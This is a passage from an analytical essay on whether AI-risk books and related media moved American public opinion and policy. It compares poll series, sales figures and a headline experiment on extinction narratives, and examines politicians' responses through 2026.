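In September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A politician may respond to that fear whatever its source. If the AI books helped to create it, they could have influenced governments through voters who never read them, and records of what officials read would not show that influence.

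### How many people a book can reach

Sales of the five AI books are unconfirmed. After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the bestseller lists, a commenter on the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* wondered what the ranking meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews. For comparison, Publishers Weekly's *First Week Sales of Onyx Storm Top One Million* (2025) gives sales of two much bigger hits at the American outlets that report to BookScan. The fantasy novel *Onyx Storm* sold about 1.3 million copies in its first week, and Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory* sold nearly 95,000 that same week. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so even *Onyx Storm* sold about one copy for every 200 adults that week.

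A simple formula gives the most that a book's readers could do to a national poll:

change in percentage points = 100 × readers × share of readers newly persuaded ÷ number of adults

Most polls question one or two thousand people, too few to detect how even a very successful AI book changed its readers' opinions. A million American readers would be a huge success for a book of this kind. In a typical poll, about 45 per cent of people already say they are worried that AI will end humanity, so if the readers resembled everyone else, at most 550,000 of them could become newly worried. Even if all of them did, the national figure would rise by 0.2 points. To detect a change that small reliably, a pollster would have to question nearly a million people before the book came out and as many again afterwards.

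An ordinary poll might just detect a rise of five points, but that would take about 24 million readers, with every unworried one changing their mind. Even if each of the 550,000 converts persuaded two friends, the rise would be only about 0.6 points.

More people watched Yudkowsky and Soares than read their book. MIRI says that millions have viewed their interviews and appearances, including one with the video-maker Hank Green, and that other people have made videos explaining parts of the book. The views include people outside the United States and people who watched twice. If five million different American adults watched, and one in ten became newly worried, the national figure would rise by 0.2 points, the same as if the imaginary book with a million readers had persuaded all of them. The interviews could easily have changed more minds than the book, but their effect would be just as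 hard to see in a poll.

Films and news reach even more people. Studios hope to sell millions of tickets for a film like the *Mission: Impossible* that Biden watched at Camp David. Many people can also judge AI from using it. In a survey of adult citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 37 per cent used AI tools at least weekly, which would be nearly 100 million people. That experience may reassure or alarm them, but far more people have it than have read Bostrom.

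### One question, asked for three years

Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that most surveys about AI give only a snapshot of opinion. One exception is the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample the question in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two from 2025. The question appeared again in the 2026 survey.

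| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | Weeks after GPT-4 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | Weeks after the Bletchley Park summit |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | Two years after ChatGPT |
| March 2025 | Unconfirmed | 37% | Six months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | Eleven weeks before the book |
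| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | Six and a half months after the book |

Concern rose two points between the last reading before the book and the first one after it. Two samples of this size can easily differ by five points by chance, so the series shows no sign that the book changed public opinion. The book could still have had a small effect, or a larger one that had faded by the spring. A lasting rise of ten points would very probably have been visible, unless something else was making people less worried at the same time.

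The clearest changes came earlier, when concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered most of the loss by June 2025. MIRI had begun asking for preorders in May, but that campaign was aimed largely at existing supporters and can't explain the recovery.

People's general opinion of AI explains it better. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. In YouGov's April 2026 survey it was 46 per cent, so it too had levelled off. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. People who have come to dislike AI for such reasons may also say they are more worried about extinction, even if they have heard no new argument about it.

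This American series starts after ChatGPT, so it can't show how much ChatGPT changed opinion, but a British series can. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *The Precipice* all came out during those six years. YouGov connects the rise with ChatGPT and with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and doesn't mention any books.

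Even the American series is less consistent than it looks in the table. The April 2023 poll had only three questions. In the 2026 survey, the question about extinction came after 29 others, on subjects including fake videos, lost jobs and whether AI should decide when to kill. Those earlier questions could make people more anxious, or make extinction seem remote compared with problems they already know. Later in April 2023, YouGov asked about several possible causes of extinction, and at least four worried more people than AI did.

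### Why the polls of 2026 don't extend the series

YouGov is not known to have asked its question again after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Other pollsters asked about extinction that year, but each used its own wording.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from the start of the summer. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives most of the answers to Politico's question, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later. The table also includes an August 2023 poll that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. WIOD reported that poll in *Poll* (2023).

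| When | Who answered | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Registered voters | Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% said likely |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How large is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said moderate, significant or almost certain |
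| Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Differences in question wording could explain why the three results from 2026 rose from 27 to 73 per cent in four months. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone will not call extinction likely, but she may well call the risk moderate, and she will certainly be concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival. She could have contributed to all three results without changing her mind. The earlier polls had the same problem. In August 2023, about three-quarters of voters agreed that AI could someday threaten humanity, but when YouGov asked its usual question, 46 per cent were concerned in April and 43 per cent in November.

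Poll answers are sometimes logically inconsistent. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 per cent were worried that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so the figure for AI alone should be no higher, yet it was 45 per cent in April 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but people who read the word "technology" probably don't think of every technology that might end the human race.

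Support for a pause depends just as much on the options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found just under two-thirds of Americans in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Politico asked people to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for the benefits, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Because the questions differ, the decline across these three figures is not evidence that the events of 2026 made Americans less cautious.

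The one fair comparison from that year comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do people more harm than good in their daily lives. In September 53 per cent said more harm, little changed from March, despite the July attack and Coxon's resignation. Fear of extinction could still have risen sharply, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and be terrified of its successors. YouGov could help settle this by repeating its old question.

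Pollsters also tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news. Politico's interviews began five days after Coxon resigned. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October, a poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent held that view. These polls were taken at the height of the alarm, and there are few comparable polls from quieter months.

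A poll that Yahoo commissioned after the 2025 book came out illustrates another difficulty. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers the survey, which YouGov conducted with 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October. In it, 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is also right, at least one person in ten must have expected AI to destroy humanity without ever becoming smarter than people. That view is possible, because people could use a fairly stupid AI to start a war, but it is very different from the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares.

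### Experiments on headlines and arguments

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show how a message affects people, because the researcher decides at random who sees it. The largest relevant one, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested news stories on 10,800 people recruited online for three studies between February and June 2024. Most were American, and 1,500 were British.

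Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group saw five about harms AI already causes, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. They then asked participants what they thought AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

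The alarming headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, roughly as if one person in four had moved up a step. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

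They mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as its critics often claim, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, people who saw the alarming headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction, but the third study found no such drop. Every group in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

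The result makes it easier to compare a book with the news. Suppose that half of all adults see alarming headlines and that the quarter-step effect lasts. The national average would then rise by about 0.125 on the five-point scale. A book with a million readers would raise it by only 0.015, even if it moved every reader from the bottom of the scale to the top, which is unrealistic. The news would therefore have about eight times the book's effect. But the headlines' effect may not last, because people saw them and answered the questions in the same survey. Someone who spends a week reading Bostrom's book may remember it for years.

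Three other tests come closer to the experience of reading an argument. AI Impacts, a research group, tested individual arguments about AI risk on members of the public, and Vael Gates gave readings on the subject to machine-learning researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters who were worried about AI to exchange arguments with sceptical ones. The size of the effects in all three is unconfirmed. A book also takes longer to read than a single argument or article, and has room to answer one objection after another.

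No published experiment is known to have tested how reading a whole book about AI risk affects people's opinions. A researcher could run one cheaply by paying several hundred people to read *Human Compatible* and several hundred similar people to read a book on an unrelated subject, then asking both groups about AI risk six months later. Without such a test, nobody can say how persuasive these books are to readers who didn't choose them.

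### How a book's ideas travel without it

A book's readers are too few to move a poll much by themselves, but journalists, broadcasters and film-makers who read it can reach many more people. One programme with a large audience can introduce more people to Bostrom's argument than his book did. The argument could also have reached the public through a few thousand attentive readers, by the same two-step flow that carried *Superintelligence* from Musk to other executives.

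There is some evidence that the books gave people stories to tell. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic in the arts and humanities says that the books by Tegmark and Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" that make the dangers of general AI very easy to talk about. The academic sees this as a problem, because the risk that is easiest to discuss isn't necessarily the greatest. Bostrom's stories about sparrows and paperclips have spread much further than his formula for the speed of a takeoff.

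MIRI makes a stronger claim for its own book. It says that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence, that ideas such as "grown, not crafted" are increasingly part of public discussion, and that strangers and friends seem more aware of the danger. MIRI gives no count of articles, and its employees' friends are not a random sample.

A researcher could check the claim by counting how often a phrase from the book appears in a fixed set of newspapers. "Superintelligence" would be a poor choice, because OpenAI's leaders used the word before the book came out and Trump has since applied it to all AI. "Grown, not crafted" would be much better, because a journalist who uses that exact phrase probably got it from Yudkowsky and Soares, directly or indirectly. No such count is known, and no published search data connect interest in AI extinction with a book's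 release.

Journalists could also learn about AI risk from sources other than books. ChatGPT caused much more of the alarm in 2023 than any book did. *Big bang, low bar* describes how extinction became a topic in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year. *Nature* also published an editorial that year telling people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI was already causing harm.

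In 2026 executives' warnings were again prominent. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their product might destroy humanity. Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. People can evidently believe an alarming statement from someone they don't much like, since 74 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

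The fear was also similar across countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports on a Politico poll of adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, in which more than half in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The figure was close to two-thirds in both France and the United States. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller in America and Britain, but nothing suggests it was nearly as well known in France. News that reached all six countries at once is a more natural explanation for the similarity.

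The indirect route can also change what institutions pay attention to without changing many people's opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against the idea that extinction stories distract individuals, but notes that the result doesn't settle how such stories affect funding, regulation or the choice of experts. A committee with time for one hearing has to choose between bias and extinction, even if newspaper readers can worry about both.

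### Whether worried voters changed any lawmaker's position

The books could influence government through the public only if voters cared enough about extinction to make politicians respond. In early summer 2026, few did. Jain reports that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 per cent did both.

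A week earlier, a Fox News poll had suggested far more urgency. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77 per cent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Both results can be true, because a person asked only about AI regulation may call it urgent but put the cost of living and health care first when asked to rank all issues. Elected officials have more reason to fear the second answer. Jain's poll came before the July attack, so AI may have moved up voters' lists by the November elections.

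In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Harris's thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze. Among Harris's voters, 58 per cent supported a pause, compared with 44 per cent of Trump's. Politico called its findings a sign of an emerging "tech-skeptical realignment" of American politics.

The timing makes it hard to say that the poll influenced anyone. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for mandatory safeguards and testing in a video on 15 September, the day before Politico published the poll results. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also joined the calls for a pause that month. According to Digi24, she argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too.

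Bernie Sanders is the clearest example of a politician using public opinion about AI. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that, in his December speech, he called the local votes against data centres "an unmistakable message" and said Congress must start listening to the American people. He cited the votes in support of a bill against superintelligence, but they were about construction, and many voters had more local reasons. Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

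Sanders also can't have formed his position in response to the votes, because he had wanted a moratorium on data centres since 2025 and announced his bill two months before the elections. He used public opinion symbolically, much as Brad Sherman had used the book.

Better evidence would be a member of Congress who opposed strict limits on AI, changed position, and named voters' fear of extinction as the reason. No such member is confirmed. Some Democratic press officers objected when NOTUS called their members critical of AI. They evidently thought that looking hostile to AI could still hurt those members, even though most Americans told pollsters they were worried about it.
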